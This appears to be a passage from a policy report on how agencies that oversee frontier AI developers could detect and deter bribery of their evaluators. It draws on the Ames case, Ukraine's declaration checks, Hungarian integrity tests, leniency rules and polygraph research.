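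A contact register records each meeting or call, who took part and what they discussed. If the developer has to keep its own register, the agency can compare the two and ask about any meeting that appears in only one. A conversation that both sides want to hide won't appear in either register, but it is easier to prove that an entry is false than to prove that an official had a corrupt motive.

Job talks need a separate rule. US officials who file public declarations must notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate a private job. That may be too late for an AI evaluator, because the hope of a job can influence her before any negotiation begins. In the KPMG case, Jeffrey Wada leaked inspection plans while he was only hoping for a job. An agency could require developers to report every application or approach involving one of its overseers, so that it doesn't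 have to rely on the overseer's own disclosure.

### Disclosure, divestment and blind trusts

Journalists, competitors and former colleagues can check a public declaration, and one of them may notice that the official left out a house. Usually only ethics officers see a confidential declaration, which protects privacy better and may persuade officials to give more detail, but its value depends on whether those officers check it. The US government uses both, with public declarations for senior officials and confidential ones for many of the less senior staff whose work affects companies.

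Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place, while divestment removes it by making the official sell the asset. Federal employees can sometimes postpone the capital gains tax on such a sale, which lowers the cost of selling. But an official who used to work for an AI company may own private shares that she can't sell without the company's consent. She would then have to ask a favour of a company she oversees, or stay out of every decision that affects it.

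In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the official's assets and doesn't tell her what they are. This works for a portfolio of ordinary shares because the trustee can gradually replace them. It offers little protection when the asset is a large block of private AI shares, because the official knows what she put in and can guess that the trustee hasn't sold it. The trustee must also be independent. President Trump's trust, which the White House cites in the World Liberty dispute, would not meet the US standard for a blind trust because his children manage it.

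Divestment seems the safest rule for an overseer who makes important decisions about AI companies. Confidential declarations can help the agency check that she has followed it.

### The Aldrich Ames case

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then Russia from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. An AI official who sold confidential test results to a foreign state would pose much the same problem for investigators.

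The CIA paid Ames less than $70,000 a year. In 1989 he bought a house for $540,000 in cash, and he later traded in a three-year-old Jaguar for a new one. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) estimates that between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1,397,300 and took home $336,164 in pay. Even if he spent all his pay, more than $1 million of that spending must have been funded by something other than his salary.

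In November 1989, a colleague of the CIA officer Aldrich Ames reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. The colleague knew that Ames's wife's family was not wealthy. An investigator found no mortgage on Ames's house, and by January 1990 the Treasury had given the investigator records of three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When he returned, his superiors gave him other leads to follow.

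The CIA's Office of Security reopened the matter in December 1990 but asked only one financial institution, a credit union, for records. The office found that Ames had borrowed $25,000 for the Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. Office of Security officials later said they hadn't known they could legally request records from other institutions. In April 1991 several of his colleagues described his spending to investigators, and one said he had paid cash for the house. The security officer who reviewed their statements concluded that they had no counterintelligence implications.

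Ames also passed a polygraph test that month, as he had in 1986, and the investigators became less suspicious of him. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Ames's wife's family was prosperous. The CIA put the inquiry on hold that autumn.

A joint CIA and FBI team returned to Ames's finances in spring 1992. This time the CIA requested records from his banks and credit card companies. The records showed card bills of up to $30,000 a month, about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits. Investigators matched many of the deposits to his meetings with a Soviet embassy official named Chuvakhin. Until then, family money or smuggling could have explained his wealth. The FBI arrested him more than four years after the colleague's tip.

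The match could have come much sooner. Ames had permission to meet Chuvakhin, supposedly to recruit him, but stopped filing reports on the meetings by July 1985. The FBI knew the meetings were continuing and asked the CIA two or three times for the missing reports, but they never arrived, and neither agency pursued the matter. The Treasury's records also included cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986. An AI agency that kept separate registers of money and meetings could easily make the same mistake if nobody was assigned to compare them.

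### Continuous checks on clearance holders

The Ames case prompted a 1994 law that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Oversight over Intelligence Activities* (1995) calls the most significant counterintelligence legislation Congress had ever passed. The law requires people with access to classified information to consent to government checks of their financial and travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards.

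US agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders only every five or ten years. They now increasingly use continuous vetting, in which software regularly searches criminal, credit and other records and alerts a security officer when something changes. Clearance holders must also report certain foreign contacts, foreign travel and unusual windfalls of $10,000 or more.

NSA testers hold clearances, so these checks already cover them. The checks might not cover a private evaluator or a company director, although an agency could require similar consent as a condition of access to its confidential work. They are better at finding debt than unexplained wealth, since credit reports list loans and missed payments but not bank balances. A routine credit check on Ames in September 1990 found nothing unusual, though it did provide a useful list of his local banks.

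### What Ukraine's checks have found

Ukraine's system is much larger than any AI agency would need. Officials filed more than 634,000 declarations for 2025. NACP (2026) reports that 607,708 were eligible for automated verification and that 40.26% passed. The software compares each declaration with state registers and previous declarations, and a pass means only that it found no large discrepancy or sign of certain other violations. A declaration also fails when the registers contain too little information to check it, so a failure isn't evidence of lying.

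NACP separately gives each declaration a risk score and sends the highest-scoring ones to staff for full verification, which can take up to 120 days, according to NACP's *Control of completeness of declarations*. NACP (2026) reports that in 2025 staff completed 970 full verifications and found signs of false information in 505 declarations, and that courts issued 12 guilty verdicts in such cases. In 2021 the agency found violations in 282 of 1,043 verifications, and there were no verdicts.

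NACP credits the improvement to better use of risk in choosing which declarations to verify. That is plausible, but the agency would also find more violations if its staff began counting smaller errors. Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, complains that most full verifications look at minor discrepancies and lower-level officials. Only 20 of the 358 criminal cases opened over false declarations in 2024 reached court.

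False declarations are also much more common than signs of serious enrichment. In the first ten months of 2025, NACP found signs of illicit enrichment in 13 of 846 fully verified declarations, or about one in 65. These cases may not involve bribes, since the money could come from embezzlement or tax evasion.

Penalties have often been light. One city councillor failed to declare an aircraft and several plots of land, and misreported a total of 3.7 million hryvnias (roughly $84,000) in his declaration. A court fined him 51,000 hryvnias (about $1,150) and banned him from certain public posts for a year.

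The automated check has limits, as the case of Herman Halushchenko, a former energy and justice minister, shows. It passed his declarations for both 2021 and 2024. In February 2026 prosecutors charged him with money laundering and organised crime in a case concerning the state nuclear company, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The main problem with Ukraine's corruption prevention watchdog* (2026). The charges remain unproven. Interfax-Ukraine reports that NACP began a full verification on 16 March.

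NACP's head, Viktor Pavlushchyk, says it is misleading to call this a failure of the check, because the state has no data on foreign bank accounts or cash. Software can't compare a declaration with records it doesn't have, so passing the check shouldn't protect anyone from closer examination. Transparency International Ukraine argues that NACP's own rules do give officials this protection, because a declaration that passes stays out of the normal queue for full verification even if it is high-risk. NACP's *Statement of the National Agency on Corruption Prevention* (2026) replies that every declaration that passes has a low risk score, and that the agency can still open a full verification if it receives information about a possible violation.

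The agency that checks officials' finances may itself be offered bribes. The Kyiv Independent reports that recordings published by Ukrainian anti-corruption investigators suggest a suspect in the same nuclear company case gave NACP a $20,000 bribe in May 2025. NACP said its own inquiry could not confirm this. An AI agency should have an outside body check the finances of the staff who monitor other officials' finances.

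### Why most flags will be wrong

Suppose an agency screens 1,000 officials, 10 of whom are corrupt, and the screen flags 60% of the corrupt officials and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag six corrupt officials and about 50 honest ones. Only about one in nine flagged officials will be corrupt, because honest officials outnumber corrupt ones 99 to 1.

If the agency adds a second screen of the same quality and flags only people who fail both, the results improve a great deal, provided the two screens' errors are independent. The table shows the average results, including the case where half of the honest officials who fail the first screen are certain to fail the second for the same innocent reason.

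| Who gets a flag | Corrupt officials flagged | Honest officials flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails one screen | 6 | 49.5 | 11% |
| Anyone who fails both of two independent screens | 3.6 | 2.5 | 59% |
| Anyone who fails both, if half of the false alarms repeat | 3.6 | 26 | 12% |
| Anyone who fails either of two independent screens | 8.4 | 96.5 | 8% |

If the agency flags only officials who fail both checks, it will miss more than six of the ten corrupt officials. If the same honest officials tend to fail both checks, it will also gain almost no accuracy in return. An inheritance, for example, could make someone fail checks of both bank deposits and property purchases. It wouldn't create an unrecorded meeting with an AI developer, so comparing money with contacts is probably better than adding another financial check.

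In 1988, before it investigated Ames, the CIA looked into another officer who had struggled with polygraph tests and was spending far more than his salary. The money came from his spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to the search for the spy. Meanwhile, Ames was spending Soviet money in Rome, where his colleagues openly discussed his spending.

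AI agencies have the advantage of being small. If an agency has 60 overseers and one is corrupt, a single screen will produce three or four flags on average, and staff can examine each one by hand. The agency may do even better to skip the screen and examine everyone's finances thoroughly every year or two. Ukraine can't do this, because it completes only about 1,000 full verifications a year. The CIA and FBI could have done something similar in 1991, when they had a list of 29 priority suspects, but they went on to investigate only Ames's finances.

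### What AI tools can add

For years, researchers have proposed using software to find suspicious declarations. *A Proposal for Outlier and Noise Detection in Public Officials' Affidavits* (2018) suggested looking for officials whose declared assets were statistically unusual. However, a declaration may be unusual because the official is rich, and a careful bribe-taker will try to file one that looks normal.

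Some newer tools have a narrower task. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) trained two simple classifiers to sort municipal audit reports into high and low corruption, using labels from human readers. Auditors had already investigated the municipalities and described what they found, so the classifiers only had to recognise the wording of reports that described high corruption, which is much easier than finding a bribe that no auditor has noticed.

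Tools that try to find new cases need reliable examples to learn from. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), which concerns Ecuador, attributes the limited use of machine learning against corruption to a shortage of good labelled data. In Ukraine, full verifications led to only 15 final convictions between 2024 and May 2026, according to NACP's *Full verification of declarations* (2026), and these were mostly or entirely for false declarations. There are apparently no convictions for bribing overseers of frontier AI. More capable AI models can read more documents, but that doesn't make up for the lack of convictions to learn from.

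The closest thing to a field result comes from Ukraine's own risk score, which uses set rules and weights. Transparency International Ukraine says about half of the declarations selected for full verification show no sign of an offence. That figure doesn't measure how many bad declarations the score missed. To find out, NACP would also have to fully verify a random sample of low-scoring declarations.

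An AI agency could still use these tools for the tedious work of matching records. When an evaluator takes on a new consulting client, a language model could find that the client's director also works for an AI developer. It could also find meetings that appear in a developer's records but not in an official's calendar. A person can then check these leads against the original documents. Similar tools could compare bids for testing contracts, and such comparisons might have helped with the suspected tender-rigging in Albania.

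The monitoring tools can also be rigged. Choi Yong-jeon, a professor at Daejin University, warned at a Seoul forum that someone could hide favouritism in the weights or training data of a system that looks objective, The Korea Herald reports. An agency that oversees AI companies has an extra reason to worry, because the best model for the job may come from one of them. It should at least test the tool with invented cases involving that company, and avoid sending its staff's bank records to the company's servers.

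### What monitoring misses

Payments to relatives are hard to find when the law doesn't require the official to declare those relatives' assets. NACP alleges that a police chief in the Poltava region acquired flats and cars worth about 14 million hryvnias in the names of his mother and stepfather. It also found that a finance official in Odesa could not explain the money her underage son had used to acquire 37 plots of land. Requiring officials to declare every relative's assets would be intrusive, but an agency could ask about large gifts and purchases involving parents and siblings.

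Cryptocurrency presents a similar problem if someone else holds it. In the largest case by value that NACP lists for 2025, the deputy head of a state rocket factory allegedly hid cryptocurrency and could not show that transfers to third parties were crypto investments. The false information in his declaration came to more than 229 million hryvnias. Records of the money put into such investments may be easier to find than the cryptocurrency.

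A stake in a private company may not appear in any public register, especially if the company is abroad. NACP says it cannot legally obtain foreign company or bank records directly. Transparency International Ukraine disputes this, citing the UN corruption convention and a regional data exchange. Even a declared stake can be misleading, because a private AI company has no daily share price and its value may rise greatly after the official's decision.

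A promise of a future job doesn't show up in bank records. For a few years after overseers leave, agencies can check where they work and what they earn, and compare this with the decisions they made as overseers. But a good overseer would get good job offers anyway, so a high salary proves little without evidence of an earlier promise.

### Privacy and recruitment

These checks expose the private lives of officials, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and of their spouses and children. In Ukraine, the NACP can also conduct lifestyle monitoring, which compares how officials live with what they declare. Transparency International Ukraine says some of this monitoring has lasted more than a year. It argues that monitoring without a time limit conflicts with the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It proposes a four-month limit, automatic assignment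 of cases to staff, and publication of the results.

Collecting the data also creates a security risk. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A foreign intelligence service that obtained AI overseers' declarations would learn which of them had large debts. A reasonable compromise might be to publish overseers' employers, shareholdings and gifts but keep their debts, addresses and account details confidential. The agency could store bank records separately, log everyone who opens them, and delete them after a fixed period.

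NACP keeps its risk-scoring rules secret, which makes it harder for officials to design a declaration that avoids attention, but also harder for outsiders to see whether the rules are sensible or protect someone powerful. Transparency International Ukraine wants NACP to publish them. It might be enough for an AI agency to publish the kinds of information its scoring uses and let an independent auditor inspect the exact thresholds.

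The recruitment objection may be harder to answer. An AI researcher who can earn far more at a developer might accept a lower government salary, but not if she also has to sell her shares and show strangers her family's bank statements. People who never apply for this reason are hard to count. An agency could reduce the burden by filling in recruits' forms from existing tax records, compensating them for forced sales, and requesting bank records only from people with access to important decisions or secrets.

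Prefilling declarations can make it less useful to check them against state registers. NACP lets officials copy data from state registers into their declarations, and its software then compares the declarations with state registers. The share of declarations that passed rose from 24% for 2023 to 40% for 2024. NACP says such increases may reflect better declarations and better digital services, while Transparency International Ukraine says that copying the data undermines the check. An agency that prefills declarations should therefore compare them with other sources, such as bank records or the developers' lists of payments and meetings.

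## Simulated offers, duties to report, and immunity

Bank records and contact registers can't reveal an offer that an overseer hasn't yet accepted. An agency usually learns of such an offer only if someone involved discloses it. The agency can also make an offer itself and see how the overseer responds.

### Staging an offer

An integrity test secretly puts an official in a simulated situation where she could act corruptly. U4's *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption* reviews the evidence on these tests. Targeted tests follow a complaint or other intelligence about a particular person, while random tests are meant to deter people who are not under suspicion.

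Hungary has one of the largest programmes for testing civil servants. Its National Protective Service can test nearly all government-supervised staff, except those of the defence ministry. The service must first send a detailed plan to a prosecutor, who has two working days to approve or refuse it. It can base the plan on the corruption risks of a job, even if it doesn't suspect the person who holds it. According to Infostart's *Korrupció* (2021), the tester makes a clear offer but may not press the official to accept or appeal to her sympathy. The service can record the encounter but can't tap the official's phone or home. If she passes, it must delete the recordings within 30 days.

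Index's *Korrupt kormánytisztviselőt buktatott le a titkosszolgálat* (2024) describes one such test. The service used fictitious documents to open a case in which a company faced a fine. The official handling it contacted the company's supposed representative, met him in a public place and explained which false papers would keep the fine low. He accepted 150,000 forints (about $400) and promised similar help in future. Investigators found the marked money in his clothes, and he confessed. He was already serving a suspended sentence for the same offence, so a criminal records check should have raised concerns about him before the test.

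A similar test would be harder to run on an AI evaluator, who probably knows every leading developer and would suspect an invented one. Investigators could instead pose as investors or recruiters, or ask a real developer to cooperate. A cooperating developer might later claim that a genuine bribe was part of the test, so the prosecutor should have a written plan for the test before anyone makes an offer.

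Who authorises tests also matters, because a minister who wanted a lenient AI agency could use them against its strictest evaluators. Romania's interior minister used to order tests in secret, until criticism during the country's EU integration led to a law in 2011. Moldova's constitutional court struck down parts of the country's testing law in 2015, partly because the rules for starting a test did not protect the presumption of innocence. It seems safest to require approval from a prosecutor or judge outside the AI agency.

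A tester who offers a bribe to a private AI evaluator might commit an offence. New South Wales, Australia, passed legislation to protect people who test its police. A country that wanted to test private AI evaluators would probably need a similar law.

### Where a test becomes entrapment

The best-known staged bribes were part of Abscam, an FBI operation that became public in 1980. Agents posed as representatives of a rich Arab sheikh and offered members of Congress money for help with immigration and other favours. Middlemen who boasted of their connections brought many of the targets to the agents. Juries convicted one senator and six representatives, largely on videotape evidence. Another senator, Larry Pressler, refused the offer.

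The operation showed that staged offers can reach powerful people, whom most testing programmes don't try to test. It also led to years of litigation over entrapment. Richard Kelly, a Florida congressman, initially turned down the money but later took $25,000. A trial judge threw out his conviction because the agents had persisted after he refused, but an appeals court reinstated it.

In the United States, an entrapment defence fails if prosecutors prove that the defendant was disposed to commit the crime before agents approached him. European law is stricter about repeated offers. In *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008), an anti-corruption officer and an intermediary repeatedly offered a prosecutor $3,000 to secure an acquittal. He refused at first but eventually agreed. The European Court of Human Rights held that Lithuania had violated his right to a fair trial.

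An agency that tests overseers should therefore make one clear offer and stop if the overseer refuses. It should also record the whole exchange so that a court can check who suggested what. The size of the offer is harder to settle. An evaluator who refuses $20,000 might accept $5 million, which the developer in the earlier worked example could afford. But a court and the evaluator's colleagues may reasonably object to an offer so large that it would tempt someone who would never have received one like it in real life.

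### What a pass rate shows

The published results vary enormously, mainly because the programmes choose their subjects differently. The Hungarian figures in the table come from Infostart and the others from U4.

| Programme | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| New York police, random, 1996 sample | 355 tests of 762 officers | No criminal failures, seven procedural ones |
| New York police, targeted, same review | 45 | 12 criminal failures, one procedural one |
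| New South Wales police, targeted, 1996–1999 | 90 | 37% failed; another 24% were inconclusive or discontinued |
| Romanian interior ministry, both kinds, 2007–2010 | 118 tests of 136 employees | 38 employees |
| Hungary, 2011–2021 | 8,830 authorised | 127 criminal complaints |

Hungary's 127 complaints amount to about 1.4% of the authorised tests. The share of Hungarian officials who are corrupt could be higher, because an experienced bribe-taker may deal only with people he knows. The failure rate would be 1% if 2% of officials were corrupt and half of them accepted a stranger's offer, but also if 10% were corrupt and only a tenth of them accepted. U4 cites evidence that some Hungarian traffic police responded to the tests by demanding more bribes from foreign drivers, who were less likely to be undercover officers.

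A falling failure rate is ambiguous too. In Romania, the rate fell from 28% in 2007–2010 to 16% in 2011–2013. U4 suggests that deterrence may explain the drop, but employees may also have become better at recognising tests, or the ministry may have tested people it had less reason to suspect.

Another problem is that AI agencies have few people to test. If one of 20 evaluators is corrupt and would accept a staged offer half of the time, there is a 50% chance that all 20 pass, so a clean result would be weak evidence that none of them is corrupt.

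The tests also tend to miss senior people. According to Csuri's summary, GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, considers that Hungary's tests have curbed petty corruption, but most of them target low- and mid-level officials. According to GRECO's *Compliance Report on Hungary*, the country had satisfactorily implemented none of 29 recommendations on preventing corruption among its top executives and police. An AI agency that tested its evaluators but exempted its director would repeat this mistake.

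Targeted tests look more useful for catching an AI overseer who is already under suspicion. Random tests may still be worthwhile as a deterrent, but they hurt morale. Some New York officers became anxious about handling valuables at all. An evaluator who can easily find a better-paid job may not tolerate an employer that periodically deceives her, unless it explains the programme before she joins.

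### Reporting every approach

An agency can require overseers to report every improper approach, including offers they refuse. A refused offer is still useful evidence because whoever made it may try a colleague next. New York's police department requires officers to report known or suspected corruption. The *Twenty-Second Annual Report of the Commission* (Commission to Combat Police Corruption, 2025) treats failure to report it as a separate category of misconduct.

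For AI overseers, a deadline of one or two days for reporting an approach seems reasonable. An overseer who waits three months may be reporting only because she has heard that investigators are looking into the payer. The duty should also cover vague approaches, such as a remark by a developer's executive during a safety review that the company always looks after its friends. An overseer shouldn't have to decide whether the remark was criminal, and nobody should punish her for reporting it if it turns out to be innocent.

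The reports should go to someone the overseer's superiors don't control. After allegations against a senior New York police chief and a change of commissioner, the department removed the head of its Internal Affairs Bureau and transferred everyone out of the unit that investigated high-ranking officers. The commission's report does not say that this unit had suppressed complaints, but officers who had confided in it suddenly had to trust new people.

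If an AI agency's 60 overseers report no bribe offers in a year, it may be that nobody approached them or that they stayed silent. Staged offers can help distinguish the two by measuring how often overseers report an offer. Suppose they report real offers as often as staged ones. If they report eight out of ten, the chance that three real offers would all go unreported is below 1%. If they report only two out of ten, that chance is about 51%, so a year without reports is very weak evidence that nobody approached them.

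The estimate will usually be too optimistic, because people are more likely to report a stranger's blunt offer than a hint from a former colleague, and an overseer who accepts a real bribe won't report it. The agency also has to keep staged offers out of its count of real approaches, or the tests will make bribery attempts look more common than they are.

The most striking evidence that testing encourages reports comes from Moldova. Its anti-corruption centre held 472 training sessions on how to respond to bribe offers, and officials knew that any citizen might be a tester. In the first seven and a half months of 2014, before the law took effect, they reported 18 bribe offers and other attempts at undue influence. In the next four and a half months they reported 158, so the monthly rate rose about fifteenfold. Some of these reports may have concerned the testers' own offers, and the training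 probably contributed to the rise. Still, an official who suspects a test has a selfish reason to report, and that may be easier to sustain than an appeal to conscience.

### Freeing people who were forced to pay

The payer can also reveal a bribe but rarely has a reason to, because the law usually punishes both sides. Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed changing this in *Why, for a Class of Bribes* (2011), a paper arguing that the law should stop punishing people for paying certain bribes. His proposal covers what he calls harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund an official is holding back.

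Indian law at the time punished giving and taking a bribe equally. Basu proposed exempting the payer of a harassment bribe from punishment, doubling the official's fine and making the official return the money. Once the taxpayer has her refund, she gains by reporting the official, because she gets her bribe back and faces no punishment. She might photograph the banknotes before paying, as evidence. The official can foresee this, so he doesn't ask for the bribe.

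Basu recognised that the scheme would work less well on people who deal with officials regularly, because a payer who reports one official loses the trust of the others. It could also expose honest officials to blackmail and false accusations. Dreze (2011), in *The bribing game*, objected that Basu had not explained how the law would distinguish harassment bribes from other bribes.

Abbink, Dasgupta and their colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory game in which students in Hyderabad played citizens and officials. When only the official was liable, the share of citizens who reported a bribe demand rose from 25% to 59%, and the share of officials who asked for a bribe fell from 38% to 24%, according to ISBInsight, the magazine of the Indian School of Business. But in their 2014 paper, *Letting the briber go free*, they found that the effect weakened when officials could retaliate or when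 citizens had little to gain from reporting. An AI developer has good reason to fear retaliation, because it will need the same agency's approval for its next model.

Dufwenberg and Spagnolo (2014), in *Legalizing Bribe Giving*, turned Basu's argument into a formal model and found two weaknesses. If reporting costs the payer more than the bribe, for instance in legal fees and lost time, she stays silent. Legalising the payment could then even increase bribery, because payers would no longer fear punishment or feel that they were breaking the law. Their solution is to keep paying illegal but grant immunity to anyone who reports it. Under Basu's plan, the payer reports if

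*b* > *C*,

where *b* is the bribe she recovers and *C* is the cost of reporting. Under the modified plan she reports if

*b* + *αF* > *C*,

where *α* is the chance that the authorities would otherwise convict her and *F* is her fine. With a bribe of $10,000, a reporting cost of $15,000, a 10% chance of conviction and a fine of $100,000, she would stay silent under Basu's plan and report under theirs.

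The other weakness of immunity is that an official who can no longer safely take a bribe may not act on an application at all. In the model, officials with no safe way to take bribes issue licences only if they also suffer some consequence for withholding them. An AI agency would therefore need enforceable deadlines alongside any immunity.

India adopted something close to the modified plan in 2018. Paying a bribe is a crime there, but anyone compelled to pay by an official can avoid punishment by reporting it within seven days.

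### When a company buys the decision

Most bribes to AI overseers would probably not be harassment bribes. A developer would more often pay for an approval that its model doesn't deserve, or for advance notice of a test. Basu would not extend full immunity to payers in such cases, because they would hold something they were never entitled to. But he thinks the official should still face a much heavier punishment than the payer.

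Some cases seem to involve both kinds of bribe. In a Hungarian case from July 2026, prosecutors suspect that a businessman agreed through an intermediary to pay 3% of a government award if an official approved his application. Infostart's *Súlyos milliók miatt csapott le a TEK egy kormányhivatali vezetőre* (2026) reports that when he applied for a second award, the official's intermediary approached him and offered help again. If the allegations are true, he bought the first decision, and the official's side solicited the second bribe. The news site 444 describes another Hungarian official, in charge of licensing, who allegedly took envelopes of cash from clients at least ten times for handling their cases smoothly, which could mean ending an unfair delay or skipping a proper check.

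Once a developer has the approval it bribed an official for, immunity alone gives it little new reason to confess. Suppose a developer that confesses gets its bribe back and pays no penalty but loses the benefit of the approval. That leaves it where it would have been had it never paid, so if the bribe was worth the risk, staying silent still is, unless something has changed. In the earlier example, the approval was worth $208 million, the bribe was $1.3 million and the chance of detection was 30%. With a penalty of $200 million, the developer would confess only if it came to believe that the chance of detection was above about 51%, perhaps because an investigation had begun.

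Dufwenberg and Spagnolo suggest paying a reward that makes up for the lost benefit. They argue this can be worthwhile because a corrupt approval may harm the public far more than it profits the company. In the AI example, the reward would have to exceed about $85 million. A legislature would struggle to defend such a payment to a company that had just bribed an official, and some companies might bribe officials in order to collect it.

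Offering leniency to the individuals involved seems more promising. The executive who arranged the bribe faces prison but receives only a small part of the $208 million, and an intermediary receives even less. The official can be offered leniency too. If each side believed there was a 40% chance that someone on the other side would confess, the detection probability would rise from 0.3 to 0.58. The official's price would rise from $1.3 million to about $4.1 million, and the penalty needed to remove the developer's gain would fall from about $482 million to $144 million. The 40% is only an illustration, but distrust between the parties could deter bribery more than a much larger fine would.

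Leniency can also make a corrupt bargain more secure. Buccirossi and Spagnolo showed in 2006 that a payer who would face little punishment for confessing can enforce the deal by threatening to confess if the official takes the money and does nothing. Engel, Goerg and Yu tested a related question with the same laboratory game in both Bonn and Shanghai. When payers faced a milder punishment than officials, rather than an equal one, they reported more often, but officials also granted the improper favour more often. This experiment is closer to the case of a developer buying an approval than the Hyderabad experiment is.

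One remedy might be to give the same leniency to whoever reports first, so that an official whom a company threatens can go to the authorities herself. Competition authorities use a similar rule to break up price-fixing cartels. Companies can already get leniency for bribery in some places. Under a policy that the US Justice Department revised in May 2025, a company that voluntarily discloses a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the cause can generally avoid prosecution, though it must give up its profits from the crime. Those profits would be difficult to calculate for an AI developer, because customers who joined during an improper early release may stay for years.

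### Polygraphs and newer lie detection

An agency could also ask overseers whether anyone has offered them a bribe, and try to detect lies. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists polygraphs among 28 ways to verify an international ban on certain AI research. He suggests using lie detection on high-risk researchers and on public officials who probably know about secret projects, and funding research to improve it. He acknowledges that the reliability of polygraphs for screening is not scientifically established, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

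A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while the examiner asks questions. These measure arousal, which can come from lying but also from fear of being disbelieved. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) and found that when people had no training in beating the test, questions about a specific incident could separate lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly. They judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees in general.

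Their main example is a workforce of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A threshold that failed only about 40 innocent people would let eight spies pass. At the first setting, an AI agency with 60 overseers, one of them corrupt, would flag about nine honest people and have an 80% chance of flagging the corrupt one. It could investigate everyone it flagged, as Scher's argument suggests. The more serious danger is that investigators relax when a suspect passes, as they did with Aldrich Ames. A foreign state that bribed an overseer could also train her to beat the test.

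Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the polygraph research again in 2019 and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the National Academies' conclusions still stood. Some agencies value polygraphs because people confess when they believe the machine works. Those confessions can be useful, but they depend on the belief, so a convincing fake would also produce them.

Newer methods have similar problems. In 2012 a US appeals court upheld a decision to exclude lie-detection evidence based on a brain scan, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate in real cases. Von Schenk and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether short written statements were true, and reported in 2024 that it was right about 67% of the time, while people did no better than chance. People who chose to see the model's judgments accused others much more often. The statements concerned weekend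 plans, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would judge an overseer who has rehearsed a lie that could send her to prison.

The law limits these tools as well. Most private employers in the United States can't require polygraph tests, so an evaluation nonprofit couldn't simply copy the NSA, which requires them for all its personnel. The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, a ban that might cover some lie detectors. If an agency uses a polygraph, it should ask about a specific approach that it already has some evidence of, and it shouldn't stop investigating because someone passed or failed.

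## Getting insiders to report

An overseer who has taken a bribe will probably deny it, with or without a polygraph. But other people usually know something about it, and an agency may learn more by making it safe and worthwhile for them to report than by questioning the overseer.

### Who could know

The overseer's colleagues and assistants see her work but usually don't see the bribe. They may notice that she dropped a planned test without explanation, rewrote a junior evaluator's conclusions, or took calls from a developer that don't appear in the contact register. All of these can be innocent, so a colleague may be suspicious for months without believing there is anything worth reporting.

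Finance and legal staff at the company paying the bribe see the payment but often don't know what it bought. An accountant might find a $1.3 million invoice for "regulatory advice" from a consultancy with no employees, or a contract whose fee depends on when an agency approves a model. If the bribe is a job, the witness may be a recruiter whose manager told her to skip the interviews. A company lawyer may see the most incriminating documents, but she owes the company confidentiality and would need her own legal advice before showing them to an outsider.

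Intermediaries, such as a consultant or the overseer's brother, may know both who paid and what the payment was for. They have the most complete evidence, but they have usually committed a crime too, so leniency matters more to them than job protection.

Losing competitors see only the result, such as a rival's approval in two weeks when their own took three months. They also have an interest in making trouble for the rival. Complaining can be dangerous too, as the kidnapping of Gerond Meçe in Albania showed.

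An agency should keep weak tips and compare them with later ones. A complaint about a dropped test and a worry about an invoice may each look trivial, but together they could connect a payment with a decision.

The chance that someone reports a bribe also depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, and they decide independently. The chance of at least one report is then 92% if 50 people know, but 14% if three do. Dozens of employees may know about a safety problem in an AI model, but a careful briber would tell very few people. Reporting programmes that work well for safety problems may therefore do much worse with bribery.

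### How wrongdoing comes to light

The most optimistic figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It analyses 2,402 cases in which people enriched themselves by misusing their employer's resources. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21%, vendors 11% and competitors 2%. Tips from employees therefore exposed roughly 24% of the frauds.

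Employees exposed a smaller share of frauds at large US companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported frauds at these companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were not enough to expose fraud, and that employees, journalists and industry regulators also played a large part. According to a summary of the data in Business Ethics (2010), the companies' own governance exposed 64 of the 216 frauds. Employees exposed 17% of what appears to be the remaining 152, short sellers 15%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13% and the SEC 7%.

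In the OECD's 2014 study of foreign bribery, authorities learned of only 2% of cases from whistleblowers. They learned of 31% because a company or individual reported itself, 13% through their own investigations, another 13% through requests from other countries for legal help, and 5% from the media.

Much of this difference comes from what each study counts. ACFE asks how anyone first discovered a fraud, while the OECD asked how the authorities heard about a bribe. If an accountant tells her company's compliance office and the company then goes to prosecutors, ACFE would count the case as a tip and the OECD would count it as a self-report. The KPMG leak came to light in roughly this way. Authorities may also omit a tip from the public record to protect its source.

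In ACFE's cases, the employer had also usually lost money, so it had a reason to welcome the tip. When a developer bribes an overseer, the developer gains, and an employee who reports it may be accusing her own boss. So ACFE's 43% is probably too high for bribed overseers. The OECD's 2% probably understates how often an insider's information started a case.

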